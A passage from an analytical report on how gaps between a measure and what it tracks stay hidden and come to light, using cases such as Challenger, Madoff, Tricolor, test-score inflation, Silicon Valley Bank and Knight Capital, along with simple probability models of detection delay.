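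A moving baseline can also hide a sudden change. If the gap jumps by 10 points and stays there, the two-year average catches up completely in two years. In that time, the evidence adds up to about 4, just short of the 4.6 needed to trigger the alarm. With a fixed baseline, the examiner would find the same jump in about nine months.

People still have good reasons to use moving baselines. *Enhancing Time-Series Detection Algorithms for Automated Biosurveillance* (Tokars, Burkom and colleagues, 2009) describes a widely used method for spotting disease outbreaks that compares each day's count of patients with the average of seven recent days. Because the baseline is recent, health departments don't need a separate correction for the flu season. They leave the latest two days out of the average so that the start of an outbreak doesn't raise it, which makes the baseline about six days old.

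That works for a sudden outbreak. But suppose a clinic normally sees 26 respiratory patients a day, with a standard deviation of 5, and the number rises by one every day. The count settles at 6 above the baseline, while an alert requires 15, or three standard deviations. After four weeks the clinic has twice as many patients as before and probably still no alert. Tokars and colleagues improved the method, partly by lengthening the baseline to 28 days, and raised the share of artificial outbreaks it caught in military clinic data from 41% to 82% without more alerts. But each of those outbreaks was a one-day spike, so the tests could not measure how well the method detects a slow rise.

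Refitting the mortgage models every year hid part of their growing error in the same way.

### When only the proxy is visible

A fixed baseline doesn't help someone who sees only the proxy detect a gap between it and the goal. The school's published mark would have been 80 with or without a gap, so however long the board watched, the marks gave it no evidence about whether one existed. Holding the exam every week would only have given the board a more precise estimate of the average mark. Operators who monitor only an AI system's scores can miss its failures in the same way.

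Real proxies are seldom this uninformative. An alert analyst might have found Satyam's steady margin suspicious, but only if they knew how much an honest software company's margin varies, which the published accounts could not show. A careful fraudster can also avoid suspicion by inventing a few bad quarters.

Faster data has the same limitation. *Why companies fail* (Charan and Useem, 2002) describes Cisco, a network equipment maker with a celebrated system for tracking supply and demand in real time. After more than 40 consecutive quarters of growth, its managers had never modelled what would happen if growth stopped. Customers went bankrupt and suppliers warned of falling demand, yet in December 2000 the chief executive was still projecting 50% annual growth. The following April, Cisco wrote off $2.5 billion of unsold stock. The important warnings came from outside the tracking system,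 much as audits and tips do in fraud cases.

### Warnings before a disaster

In the 1970s the British sociologist Barry Turner studied official inquiries into accidents. He argued in *Man-Made Disasters* (1978) that most disasters have an *incubation period*, when events that contradict people's beliefs about a danger accumulate but nobody notices them or understands what they mean. The incubation period is roughly what this report calls the detection lag.

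One of Turner's main cases was Aberfan, a Welsh mining village below several heaps of mine waste. The National Coal Board started the seventh heap in 1958, on top of a spring. Part of it slid in 1963, and local officials wrote to the board about the danger to the school below. On 21 October 1966 the heap slid onto the school and nearby houses, killing 144 people, 116 of them children. Turner thought that such warnings fail partly because each person sees only some of them, and partly because organisations dismiss complaints from outsiders. The coal industry was also used to thinking of danger as underground.

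Turner's evidence is rich but one-sided. Inquiries begin after a disaster and work backwards, so investigators know which letters to look for. Other organisations may have received just as many worried letters about heaps that never moved, but nobody held inquiries into those. The cases therefore show that a long incubation can happen, but not how often a given set of warnings leads to disaster. The American sociologist Charles Perrow offered a rival account in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He argued that in tightly connected systems such as nuclear plants, several small faults can combine within minutes in ways nobody could have foreseen, so a disaster need not have a long history of missed signals.

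### The Challenger's O-rings

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven, after hot gas escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets. Rubber O-rings sealed these joints. Engineers had designed the joints on the assumption that hot gas would never damage the rings, but a damaged one was found after the shuttle program's second flight, in 1981. By January 1986, engineers had examined the boosters from 23 flights and found damage to the rings in these joints on seven of those flights.

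For *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan studied NASA's documents and interviewed people involved. She concluded that the engineers analysed each case of damage, judged it acceptable and flew again, without knowingly gambling with lives. Every safe return made the damage look more normal, a process Vaughan called the *normalization of deviance*. In the terms used above, the engineers could see the gap, but their baseline moved. On one flight, for example, hot gas had eroded a ring by a third of its radius, and officials described this as a safety factor of three. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the presidential commission that investigated the accident, objected that the rings were not supposed to erode at all.

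The night before the launch, with a forecast near freezing, engineers and managers discussed whether cold made damage more likely. They made things worse by looking only at the flights with damage, where they saw no clear pattern because damage had occurred in both cool and warm weather. Including the undamaged flights would have revealed a pattern, since all four launches below 65°F (18°C) had damaged rings, compared with three of the 19 warmer ones.

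According to Charan and Useem, Vaughan found that people push contradictory evidence aside until it is "too fascinating to ignore, too clear to misperceive, too painful to deny". Not everyone involved did so. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, warned his managers in July 1985 that a failed joint could kill the crew. On the eve of the launch, Thiokol's engineers advised against flying. The commission found that the company's managers overruled them to accommodate NASA, a major customer. By that account, pressure influenced the final decision more than normalization did, though Vaughan's explanation still fits the years of accepted damage before it.

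Vaughan's theory also rests mainly on a single disaster, the loss of the shuttle Challenger. The loss of Columbia in 2003 gave it some support, because NASA had come to treat foam breaking off the fuel tank as routine until a piece fatally damaged a wing. The investigators' report explicitly compared the two disasters. But Vaughan worked with those investigators, so their agreement is not an independent test.

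### Baselines that move with each generation

In fisheries, the baseline can shift as one generation of scientists replaces another. In a one-page opinion essay, *Anecdotes and the shifting baseline syndrome of fisheries*, Pauly (1995) argued that each generation takes the fish stocks from the start of its own career as normal. When the next generation does the same with smaller stocks, nobody measures the whole decline.

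*Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome* (Soga and Gaston, 2024) collected 73 studies from around the world that compared how people of different ages saw their environment. Of the 64 results with a clear direction, 55 showed that older people had higher baselines, meaning that they remembered a richer environment or had noticed more decline. For fish and other natural resources, 22 of 23 results showed this. In one Italian study, the youngest fishers named over 80% fewer depleted seabed species than the oldest.

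These counts ignore the size and statistical significance of each result, and they leave out 13 unclear results. The studies averaged only 2 out of 5 for quality, and Soga and Gaston suspect that fisheries journals published fewer of the studies that found no age difference. Some studies asked people how much change they had noticed, and older people would report more simply because they have lived longer. They may also remember the past as better than it was. *Evidence of the shifting baseline syndrome in ethnobotanical research* found signs of the syndrome in 54% of 84 articles about people's use of plants, but those articles usually mentioned the signs only in passing.

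*Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception* (Moore, Obradovich and colleagues, 2019) measured a moving baseline more directly, using 2.18 billion American Twitter posts from 2014 to 2016. People posted more about the weather when it was unusual for the place and season, but less so if their county had had similar temperatures in recent years. They seemed to base their idea of normal weather on temperatures from two to eight years earlier. Yet their posts about other subjects still became gloomier in extreme temperatures, even after five to ten years of them.

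Moore and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" effect, after the story of a frog that stays in slowly heated water until it dies. Real frogs don't seem to behave this way. *Heat-Induced Hatching* (Guevara-Molina, Gomes and Warkentin, 2025) reports earlier experiments in which young bullfrogs tried to escape at the same temperature regardless of how fast they were warmed.

Twitter users are not typical of the public, and people also learn about the climate from the news. Still, such a short memory has large consequences. Moore and colleagues applied their estimated moving baseline to projections for a century of very high emissions. Projected temperatures in the United States rose far above 1981–2010 levels but stayed only slightly above the moving baseline throughout, and about a quarter of the years were cooler than people would have expected.

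## What brings a hidden gap to light

A hidden gap usually comes to light when some event makes people deal directly with what the measure was supposed to track. Investors ask for their money back, a company hires a new auditor, a school district buys a different test, an employee talks, or an outsider who profits from bad news goes looking for it. Until then the gap can keep growing, even when many people suspect it.

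### A demand for cash

Bernard Madoff, a New York stockbroker and former chairman of the NASDAQ stock exchange, also managed money for private clients. He told them that he bought shares in large American companies and used options to limit the risk. According to the charges in the Justice Department's *United States of America v. Bernard L. Madoff* (2009), he instead ran a Ponzi scheme from at least the 1980s, paying clients' withdrawals with other clients' deposits. His staff invented the trades and profits on clients' monthly statements. The statements for November 2008 showed a combined balance of $64.8 billion across about 4,800 accounts.

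The balance on a Madoff client's statement was the proxy, and the money the client could withdraw was the target. For decades withdrawals did not expose the gap, because anyone who asked for money received it, and each payment looked like proof that the balance was real. Madoff could continue the scheme as long as he had enough new money to cover withdrawals, but in the financial crisis of 2008 he ran short. In the first week of December he told a senior employee that clients had asked for about $7 billion, according to the Justice Department's criminal complaint. On 10 December he confessed to two senior employees. The Justice Department's *Investment Adviser and Former Chairman of NASDAQ Stock Market Arrested* (2008) quotes him as calling the business "just one big lie" and admitting that it had been insolvent for years. He had $200 million to $300 million left.

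Madoff's clients had asked to withdraw only about 11% of the balances on their statements, and he could have paid at most about 4% of the amount they requested. By then, the gap between those balances and the money he had was almost as large as the balances.

Many people had doubted Madoff earlier. H. David Kotz, the SEC's inspector general, investigated how the agency had missed the fraud. In *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz*, Kotz (2009) told the US Senate that the SEC had received six substantive complaints between June 1992 and December 2008. One of them, submitted in three versions between 2000 and 2005, eventually listed about 30 warning signs under the title "The World's Largest Hedge Fund is a Fraud". In 2004, SEC examiners also found emails at an investment firm whose employees had worked out from public information that the options exchange did not have enough trading volume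 for the trades Madoff claimed to make. He could not have traded privately on that scale either, because nobody could think who would have taken the other side.

The SEC opened three examinations and two investigations into this part of Madoff's business. Each time, its staff came close to a record that Madoff did not control.

| SEC inquiry | Independent record within reach | What SEC staff did |
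|---|---|---|
| 1992 | The central depository's list of shares held for Madoff | Got the records from Madoff instead of the depository |
| 2004–05, first examination | Trading data held by the NASD, the industry's own regulator | Drafted a letter asking for the data but never sent it |
| 2004–05, second examination | Records of the institution that Madoff said cleared his trades | Learned that the account had no activity in the period and did not follow up |
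| From 2006 | The NASD's data on options positions | Learned that Madoff had none on the date in question and went no further |

The depository's records would have shown that Madoff didn't hold the shares he reported to investors. Time's *SEC Internal Review Cites Multiple Failures on Madoff* reports that the January 2005 statement of one fund that invested through him listed $2.5 billion of large-company shares, while the depository held less than $18 million of such shares for him. Madoff once gave SEC examiners his account number there. Talking Points Memo reports that he later told the inspector general he had expected them to call the depository on Monday morning and end the scheme, and was astonished when they didn't. After the scheme collapsed in 2008, the SEC needed one phone call and a few days to confirm that he had not placed any trades with his investors' money.

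A sound second measure existed for at least 16 years before anyone with the power to act used it. The SEC's inquiries even helped the fraud, because Madoff told hesitant investors that the agency had examined him, which persuaded some to invest. Several private firms also checked him, saw the same warning signs and decided not to invest, which protected their own money but didn't stop the fraud.

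### Collateral counted twice

Tricolor Holdings, a Texas company, made car loans to people with poor credit. It raised the money from banks and bond investors and pledged the car loans as collateral. If a company pledges the same loan to two lenders, each lender's list of collateral looks correct on its own. The double counting shows only when someone compares the lists or when both lenders try to collect.

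Prosecutors say Tricolor did this on a large scale. According to the law firm Cadwalader's summary of the indictment, the company pledged about $2.2 billion of collateral when only about $1.4 billion was available, so more than a third of the lenders' security did not exist. The SEC (2026) sued three former executives on 18 August 2026, alleging a scheme that ran from at least 2020 until the company's bankruptcy in September 2025. Tricolor raised more than $1.9 billion from bond investors during that period. Romero (2026), in *SEC accuses Tricolor executives of hiding $800 million collateral hole*, reports that the agency also accuses them of filling the bond pools with dead loans.

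The gap came to light through a collateral audit that Tricolor was slow to complete. In August 2025, lenders began asking about the delay and about loans that seemed to back more than one debt. They had also noticed that some loans Tricolor reported as up to date had balances that weren't falling. Payments reduce a loan's balance, so Tricolor's own figures were inconsistent. According to the indictment, as reported by Fortune (2025), lenders confronted the executives in late August, and the executives first tried to conceal the fraud. The company was bankrupt within weeks.

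Two executives pleaded guilty on 16 December 2025 and are cooperating with prosecutors, according to the Justice Department. Law360's *Tricolor's Ex-COO Cops To Fraud Charges Tied To Collapse* reports that the former chief operating officer has also pleaded guilty. The claims against the former chief executive, Daniel Chu, are still allegations in these documents.

Madoff's clients found out when they asked for cash he didn't have. Tricolor's lenders discovered the alleged fraud at an earlier stage, by comparing records, but it was already about five years old. A lender who compared balances with payment status in 2021 might have caught it while the missing amount was much smaller.

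### A new auditor or a new test

Companies also expose gaps by changing auditors. An auditor who has approved a company's accounts for years has to explain those approvals if this year's accounts turn out to be false, which a new auditor does not. The existing auditor may also lose business by speaking up. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) found that auditors who exposed a client's fraud were more likely to lose the client than auditors who did not, and found no significant sign that they gained other clients in return. When the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, all its clients had to change auditors at once, which later let economists estimate how much fraud usually stays hidden.

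Changing the measuring instrument can reveal a hidden gap, just as changing the auditor can. When researchers at West Virginia University drove Volkswagen's diesel cars on ordinary roads with portable equipment, they measured very different emissions from those recorded in laboratory tests.

In *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing on Achievement* (1991), Daniel Koretz, Robert Linn and colleagues studied a large urban school district in the United States that had used the same commercial achievement test for several years. In 1987 the district switched to a similar test from another publisher, and the average mathematics score of third-graders (aged eight or nine) immediately fell by about half a school year. Scores then climbed, and by 1990 they were about as high as in the last year of the old test.

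In 1990, the researchers gave the old test to a random sample of third-grade classes. The children scored about half a school year below those who had taken it in 1986. Teachers had stopped preparing classes for that test, and the gains on it had disappeared. Someone who saw only the official results might have concluded that the schools had a bad year in 1987 and then recovered.

The simplest explanation for the whole pattern is that much of what the children had gained was specific to whichever test the district was using. Other explanations could account for one fall but not both. The publishers of the two tests might have compared children with different national samples, which would make one test look harder. That could explain the fall in 1987, but not the fall between 1986 and 1990, because children took the same test in both years. Children may also have tried less hard in 1990, when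 the old test no longer counted, but the fall in 1987 happened on an official test that did count.

In *Assessments and Accountability* (2000), Linn showed the same pattern in state test results. Scores rise for several years under one test, drop sharply when the state replaces it, and then rise again under the new one. Each drop reveals only the part of the gap that doesn't carry over to the new test. If both tests use multiple-choice questions, for example, the part that comes from drilling children in eliminating wrong answers stays hidden. Goodhart's law applies to the new test too, so the gap begins to grow again the following year.

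### Who finds out

Dyck and colleagues tried to establish who first exposes fraud at large companies. They collected 216 alleged frauds that had led to shareholder lawsuits between 1996 and 2004, all at American companies with assets of more than $750 million. They read about 800 news articles per case to find who had set the exposure in motion. This was often not the person who became famous for it. For instance, they credited the Texas edition of *The Wall Street Journal* with exposing Enron, rather than Sherron Watkins, the Enron executive whom the press called the whistleblower.

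| Who exposed the fraud | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Financial analysts | 14% |
| Regulators of the company's industry, other than financial regulators | 13% |
| Journalists | 13% |
| Auditors | 10% |
| SEC | 7% |
| Shareholders | 3% |
| Law firms | 3% |

Dyck and colleagues credited some of the remaining cases to short sellers, who borrow shares and sell them in the hope of buying them back more cheaply. Short sellers profit if bad news comes out, but they have reasons to hide their part in it, because companies may sue them or stop talking to them. The researchers therefore looked for their trades, and credited short sellers if bets against a company in the three months before the exposure were more than three standard deviations above the previous year's level.

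Auditors and the SEC, whose job is to catch fraud, together exposed only 17% of the cases. Employees and industry regulators learn about a fraud through their ordinary work, while an outside lawyer or the SEC has to search for it among thousands of honest companies. Journalists matter more in large cases. Their share rises from 13% to 24% when cases are weighted by the fines and settlements that followed, perhaps because exposing a small accounting error does little for a journalist's reputation.

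Knowing about a fraud isn't enough to make people report it. Of the employees who came forward under their own names, 82% said they had lost their jobs, left under pressure or had their duties significantly changed as a result. Rewards seem to encourage reporting. An American law gives people who report fraud against the government between 15% and 30% of the money recovered, and such fraud is common in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care and 14% of those in other industries. Legal duties seem to matter too. The share of frauds exposed by auditors rose from 6% to 24% after a new standard in October 2002 gave them more responsibility for finding fraud, though they had also just seen from Enron and WorldCom what could happen to auditors who missed one.

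These figures probably understate the role of employees, since a journalist who appears to have discovered a fraud may have had a secret tip from an employee. They also describe only frauds that somebody exposed, at large American companies two decades ago.

The ACFE's 2026 study of fraud against employers had similar results. Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, while internal audit, the next most common method, exposed 15%. External audits exposed at most 3%. Employees provided 55% of the tips, customers 21% and suppliers 11%.

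Frauds uncovered by a tip had lasted a median of 12 months, compared with 8 months for those that companies caught by reconciling their accounts and 7 months for those they caught through automated transaction monitoring. When the police were the first to tell the company, the median was 24 months. Some of this difference probably comes from the kind of fraud, because a reconciliation catches a missing payment more easily than a bribe. Organizations with a hotline or another formal way to report fraud found it after a median of 11 months, compared with 17 months for those without one, but the organizations with one may also have been better run in other ways.

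### Why smooth growth produces shocking discoveries

If nobody checks for long enough, a slow drift can end in a large fall, as it did at the school. A simple model shows how often this happens when the date of discovery depends on chance.

Suppose a gap starts at size G₀ and grows at a constant rate r, so that after t years it is G₀eʳᵗ. Exposing events, such as a tip or a demand for cash, arrive at random at an average rate of λ a year, and the first one reveals the gap. The chance that a gap is still hidden after t years is then e^(−λt). It takes ln(x)/r years for the gap to grow to x times its starting size. The chance that it is larger than that when someone finds it is therefore

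P(gap found > x G₀) = e^(−λ ln(x)/r) = x^(−λ/r).

This is a power law with exponent λ/r. Larger values of x are rarer, but their probability falls much more slowly than under a normal distribution.

Suppose gaps grow at r = 0.20 a year and exposing events arrive at λ = 0.25 a year, or once every four years on average. The exponent is then 1.25. Half of all gaps come to light before they reach 1.7 times their starting size, but about one in 18 is more than ten times its starting size at discovery, and these account for 56% of the total size of all the gaps found. They grew at the same rate as the others but went at least 11.5 years without an exposing event. Because such large gaps are rare, someone who has seen only a few gaps might wrongly conclude that they stay small.

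The average gap found is λ/(λ − r) times the starting size when λ is greater than r. With the numbers above, the average is 5 times the starting size, nearly three times the median. If r is at least λ, the average is infinite. Each actual gap is still finite, but the average of past cases never settles down, because eventually a new case is big enough to pull it up again. An insurer who set premiums by the average of past losses would repeatedly find the premiums too low.

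The table keeps growth at r = 0.20 and changes only how often exposing events occur.

| Exposing events a year (λ) | Median gap found | Average gap found | Share above ten times the starting size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.3 × | 1.7 × | 1 in 316 |
| 0.25 | 1.7 × | 5 × | 1 in 18 |
| 0.20 | 2 × | infinite | 1 in 10 |
| 0.10 | 4 × | infinite | 1 in 3 |

Halving λ from 0.50 to 0.25 barely changes the median, but it makes a tenfold gap nearly 18 times as likely.

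A growth rate of 0.20 is realistic for at least one large fraud. The cash missing from Satyam's banks nearly tripled between March 2004 and September 2008, a growth rate (r) of about 0.24.

The ACFE's figures allow a rough test of the assumption that exposing events arrive at a constant rate. If the rate is constant and the median fraud lasts 12 months, λ is 0.69 a year, and 25% of frauds should last more than two years, 12.5% more than three and 3% more than five. The actual shares were 22%, 13% and 5%, which is a close match for such a simple model. There were slightly more very long frauds than it predicts, as one would expect if some fraudsters hide better than others. Counting undiscovered frauds would probably raise the share of very long ones further.

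At λ = 0.69 and a growth rate of 0.20, only about one gap in 2,900 would grow to more than ten times its starting size. For falsified financial statements, which typically stay hidden twice as long, λ is 0.35, and about one in 54 would. This may partly explain why company accounts produce more spectacular scandals than expense claims do, though the sums are also larger from the start.

The assumption is less reliable for any single case. A bigger gap may be easier to expose because it takes more forged documents and more cash to maintain, and if so, fewer gaps would become enormous than the model predicts. But size and age can also protect a gap, as Madoff's record of passing SEC examinations protected his. Growth must also slow eventually, because a company can't report more sales than its whole industry has customers for. With that limit, the average is very large instead of infinite.

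In the model, the regularity of checks matters as well as their number. If an independent examiner compares the proxy with the target exactly every four years, a gap growing at 0.20 can reach at most 2.2 times its starting size before the next check. If random events with the same average frequency expose the gap instead, one gap in 18 grows more than tenfold, because the events are sometimes very far apart.

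A regular check helps only if it tests what the measure is supposed to track, and none of the SEC's five inquiries into Madoff did. A fraudster who knows the date can also prepare, for example by borrowing money for a day so that the bank balance looks right. The ACFE found that surprise audits were associated with lower losses and faster detection. An examiner can make checks both regular and unannounced by promising one at least every four years without giving the date.

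## Known facts with a late reaction, and failures that really were sudden

People may not act on a gap even after it has been exposed. Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian bank for technology companies, published figures that revealed huge losses on its bonds about four months before its depositors fled. Other failures are sudden, with no long-standing gap to discover. Knight Capital's order-routing software lost about $10 million a minute while it malfunctioned on 1 August 2012, and it had not been causing unnoticed losses before then.

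### Why nobody moves first

Bad news can build up in a market for a long time before it crashes on a day when nothing new has happened. Caplin and Leahy (1994), in *Business as Usual, Market Crashes, and Wisdom after the Fact*, explain this in three stages. At first, each firm has private information but keeps to its routine, so others learn nothing from watching it. Eventually a few firms have seen enough to change course. The rest of the market then notices, works out what the change means, and responds.

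Suppose 1,000 firms are each building a factory for the same new product. Demand will be either strong or weak, and at first both look equally likely. Every month each firm gets one private hint, perhaps from a customer, that is right 60% of the time. Abandoning a half-built factory is expensive, so a firm stops only when it is at least 90% sure that demand is weak.

Each bad hint multiplies the odds of weak demand by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each good hint divides them by 1.5. After five bad hints in a row, a firm is 88% sure that demand is weak, and after six it is 92% sure. Even a firm that gets only bad hints therefore keeps building until month six.

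If demand is weak, about 600 of the first month's hints are bad, compared with about 400 if it is strong. Anyone who could add them up would know the answer after one month. But firms keep their hints to themselves, and from outside the 1,000 building sites look the same either way. In month six, about 47 firms have had only bad hints, and they stop work. Only about 4 would have stopped if demand were strong, so competitors who count the idle sites realise that it is weak. A typical firm has had four bad hints and two good ones, so it thought the chance of weak demand was 69% and kept building. After seeing the idle sites, the firm is almost certain that demand is weak, and it stops too.

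Demand was just as weak in month one. The crash came in month six only because that was when the most pessimistic firms reached their limit. About 54% of the firms had received more bad hints than good ones, so a majority can truthfully say afterwards that they had doubts. Hindsight bias then leads more firms to say the same.

Caplin and Leahy apply the model to investment and outline how it could explain bank runs, political upheavals and the international debt crisis. *Investment, Private Information, and Social Learning*, a Bank of Canada study of semiconductor plants, tested the model's main predictions. Firms installing a significant new technology were more likely to suspend a project when others suspended theirs. This fits the model, because those firms probably had the most to learn from each other.

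Firms can also close projects at the same time for reasons unrelated to learning. *Investment Busts, Reputation, and the Temptation to Blend in with the Crowd* models entrepreneurs who know their projects have failed but keep them going until a general downturn, when closing one looks less like personal incompetence. An outsider would see the same wave of closures as if the entrepreneurs had only just learned of the failures.

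### When checking isn't worth the cost

In Caplin and Leahy's model, the information exists but is scattered. *Collateral Crises* (Gorton and Ordoñez, 2014) describes a market where nobody has the information because it isn't worth paying for.

Suppose a lender makes short-term loans of $100 against collateral that is worth $150 if sound and nothing if bad. Checking a piece of collateral costs $12. If 10% of all collateral is bad, a check saves the lender an average of $10, so the lender doesn't bother. In general, with a chance b that the collateral is bad, a loan of L and a checking cost of c, a check is worthwhile only if

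bL > c.

As long as nobody checks the collateral, owners of bad collateral can borrow too, and lending and output grow. What lenders once knew about each piece of collateral goes out of date, and eventually they treat every piece as being of average quality.

Moderately bad economic news then raises the estimated share of bad collateral from 10% to 15%. Checking the collateral for a $100 loan now saves $15 on average and costs $12, so checking becomes worthwhile for all lenders at once, because they were all relying on the same average. A borrower can avoid a check by asking for no more than $80, the largest loan that isn't worth checking ($12/0.15). Lending per borrower falls by 20%, although the expected value of the collateral has fallen by less than 6%, from $135 to $127.50, and would still cover a $100 loan. *Ignorance, Debt and Financial Crises* (2021) similarly concludes that after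 bad news, people trade less than the collateral's expected value would support, because they fear dealing with someone who knows more.

The panic of 2008 partly followed this pattern. Financial firms had been borrowing heavily for very short periods against mortgage-backed securities, which few lenders examined closely. The models that predicted mortgage defaults had been getting worse for years. When subprime losses mounted, lenders could not easily tell which securities contained the bad loans, so they also pulled back from borrowers with sound collateral. In slides on their theory, Gorton and Ordoñez describe financial crises as sudden but not caused by large shocks. The mortgage losses of 2008 were large, however, so their theory explains the speed and breadth of the panic better than the losses that started it.

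Constant checking would not necessarily be better. In the model, a planner acting for everyone would check more than private lenders do, but would sometimes accept a risk of crisis because unchecked loans also finance useful production.

### Silicon Valley Bank: the published loss

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) published the relevant numbers itself, so its depositors did not need to investigate anything. In 2021 its deposits rose from $102 billion to $189 billion, and it put much of the money into mortgage bonds issued by US government agencies. The bonds carried little risk of default but paid only about 1.6% a year. When interest rates rose in 2022, newly issued bonds paid more and the old ones lost value. The Federal Reserve's *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank*, part of its 2023 review of the failure, puts the average duration of the bonds that SVB planned to keep at 6.2 years, so a one-point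 rise in rates lowered their value by roughly 6%.

American accounting rules let a bank record bonds at roughly what it paid for them if it intends to keep them until they mature, but it must still disclose their market value. SVB Financial Group's *Form 10-Q* (2022), the parent company's report for the quarter to 30 September, listed these bonds at $93.3 billion on the balance sheet and, on the same line, gave their market value as $77.4 billion. The difference of $15.9 billion slightly exceeded the company's equity of $15.8 billion. At the end of 2021, the difference had been less than $1 billion.

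In this report's terms, the balance-sheet value was the proxy and the market value was a second measure. Anyone could have calculated the gap between them by subtraction. William C. Martin, a former hedge fund manager who was betting against the shares, posted the figures on Twitter on 18 January 2023 and wrote that the bank would be "functionally underwater" if it had to sell everything. *For nearly 2 months, a short seller was warning on Twitter* (Lee, 2023) reports that two of Martin's good friends nevertheless left their money in the bank. The *Financial Times* described the loss on 22 February in *Silicon Valley Bank profit squeeze in tech downturn attracts short sellers* (Kinder, McCrum and colleagues, 2023).

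Shareholders had already partly reacted. The company's market value had fallen from a peak of more than $44 billion to $17 billion, partly because of the slump in technology, and bets against the shares had been increasing since April 2022. But on 1 March 2023, 12 stock analysts rated the shares a "buy", 11 a "hold" and one a "sell", and the credit rating agency Moody's had not changed its rating since 2007.

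Bank supervisors also knew about the problem. According to the Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways*, examiners identified weaknesses in how SVB managed interest-rate risk in 2020, 2021 and 2022, but did not issue a formal finding until November 2022. They planned to lower the bank's rating for this risk, but SVB failed before they finished. The reviewers blamed a culture in which supervisors kept collecting evidence and seeking consensus. They also found that SVB had changed the assumptions in its risk models so that the measured risk fell, while the actual risk remained. The Federal Reserve's *Preface* (2023) warns that the reviewers had the benefit of hindsight about which facts would matter. But the supervisors had recorded the weaknesses at the time, so the criticism of their delay does not depend on hindsight.

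### Silicon Valley Bank: the run

On 8 March 2023, SVB announced that it had sold $21 billion of other bonds at an after-tax loss of $1.8 billion and planned to raise $2.25 billion by selling shares. It already carried those bonds at market value, so the sale revealed no new loss, but depositors learned from the announcement that the bank needed money. On the same day Silvergate, another Californian bank, announced that it was closing.

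Within eight hours the next day, customers asked to withdraw about $42 billion, nearly 25% of SVB's deposits, according to California's banking regulator, the DFPI (2023). By the close of business the bank's cash balance was about $958 million below zero. Its managers expected withdrawals of more than $100 billion on 10 March, which would have brought the two-day total to about 85% of deposits. The regulator closed the bank that morning.

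| Date | Event | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| January–September 2022 | The loss on bonds grows from under $1 billion to $15.9 billion | Onset |
| Early November 2022 | SVB publishes its figures for September | Disclosure |
| November 2022 | Supervisors issue a formal finding on interest-rate risk | Slow official reaction |
| 18 January 2023 | Martin posts the figures on Twitter | Public warning |
| 22 February 2023 | The *Financial Times* reports the loss | Wider warning |
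| 8 March 2023 | SVB announces the bond sale and share issue | Trigger |
| 9 March 2023 | Customers request $42 billion | Depositors' reaction |
| 10 March 2023 | The regulator closes the bank | Failure |

The September figures became public within about six weeks, but depositors did not run until four months later. Disclosure made the information available, but people discovered the loss at different times. The supervisors had enough information in 2022, Martin had it by January, and many depositors may have learned of the loss only on 8 or 9 March.

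Flannery and Sorescu (2023) argue that the losses became salient only when the company sought to issue shares. Depositors who already knew about the losses could still reasonably leave their money in the bank as long as others did. Their main danger was leaving late, because the bank could pay the first customers in full but not everyone at once, and about 94% of deposits were uninsured. Caplin and Leahy's model fits SVB only in part, because the loss was public but depositors could not see how close the others were to leaving. On 9 March they could, because many of them were start-ups that shared investors and talked to one another online.

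Kelly and Rose (2025) explain the bank runs of 2023 less by balance-sheet measures than by the banks' business models and institutional depositors. At SVB, securities made up 55% of assets, compared with 25% at other large American banks, and 94% of deposits were uninsured, compared with 41%. Because SVB was unusual in both respects, its failure alone is not enough to tell which mattered more, but a bank with the same bond losses and mostly insured depositors would probably have had more time.

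### Damage from the run itself

Martin described SVB as underwater, which seems to contradict the DFPI's order closing the bank. The order described SVB as in sound financial condition before 9 March. A smaller example shows how each view could make sense.

Suppose a bank holds $100 of bonds that pay 1.6% a year and pays its depositors 1%. Interest rates then rise, and the bonds' market price falls to $83. If the depositors stay, the bank earns 60 cents a year and eventually gets back its $100. The depositors are in effect covering the loss by accepting less interest than they could get elsewhere. If they all leave, the bank has to sell the bonds for $83 and is $17 short. The bonds had lost that value before the run, but the bank could have survived the loss if the depositors had stayed.

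A run also creates new losses. If buyers know that the bank has to sell today, they may offer only $78, which adds $5 to the shortfall. The bank's borrowers must find another lender, and its staff and advisers spend months dismantling a business that was still working a week earlier. Treating the whole cost of a collapse as a previously hidden loss therefore exaggerates how large the gap was before the run.

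Some of the damage spreads to other institutions. Signature Bank also failed that month. The Congressional Research Service's *The Silicon Valley Bank Failure's Capital Markets Implications* (2023) reports that shares in regional banks were down nearly 20% for the year by 17 March, while the wider stock market was up about 2%. But this fall doesn't reflect only harm from the run, because investors were also discovering, or finally taking seriously, similar bond losses at other banks.

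Even a sensible reaction can set off a run if people misread it. The Federal Reserve's inspector general partly blamed SVB's managers for poorly communicating their plan to raise capital (Federal Reserve OIG, 2023). If the bank had quietly raised the same money in mid-2022, it might have frightened fewer people.

### Knight Capital

Knight Capital handled about 10% of all trading in American listed shares. One of its systems, a router, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to stock exchanges. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how this router failed.

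The router contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. While Power Peg was in use, a counter added up the shares bought or sold for each customer and stopped the router when the order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved this counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked. Power Peg could no longer stop when an order was complete, but this made no difference as long as nothing switched it on.

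In July 2012 Knight prepared the router for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. Its engineers wrote code to replace Power Peg and reused the switch that had once turned Power Peg on. From 27 July, technicians installed the new code in stages on the router's eight servers. One technician missed a server, and nobody checked the work.

When the programme began on 1 August, seven servers handled their orders correctly. On the eighth server, the reused switch turned on Power Peg, which kept sending orders to the market long after customers had received all their shares. Over about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. Knight ended up with unwanted positions of about $3.5 billion in shares it had bought and $3.15 billion in shares it had sold without owning them. It lost more than $460 million getting rid of these positions.

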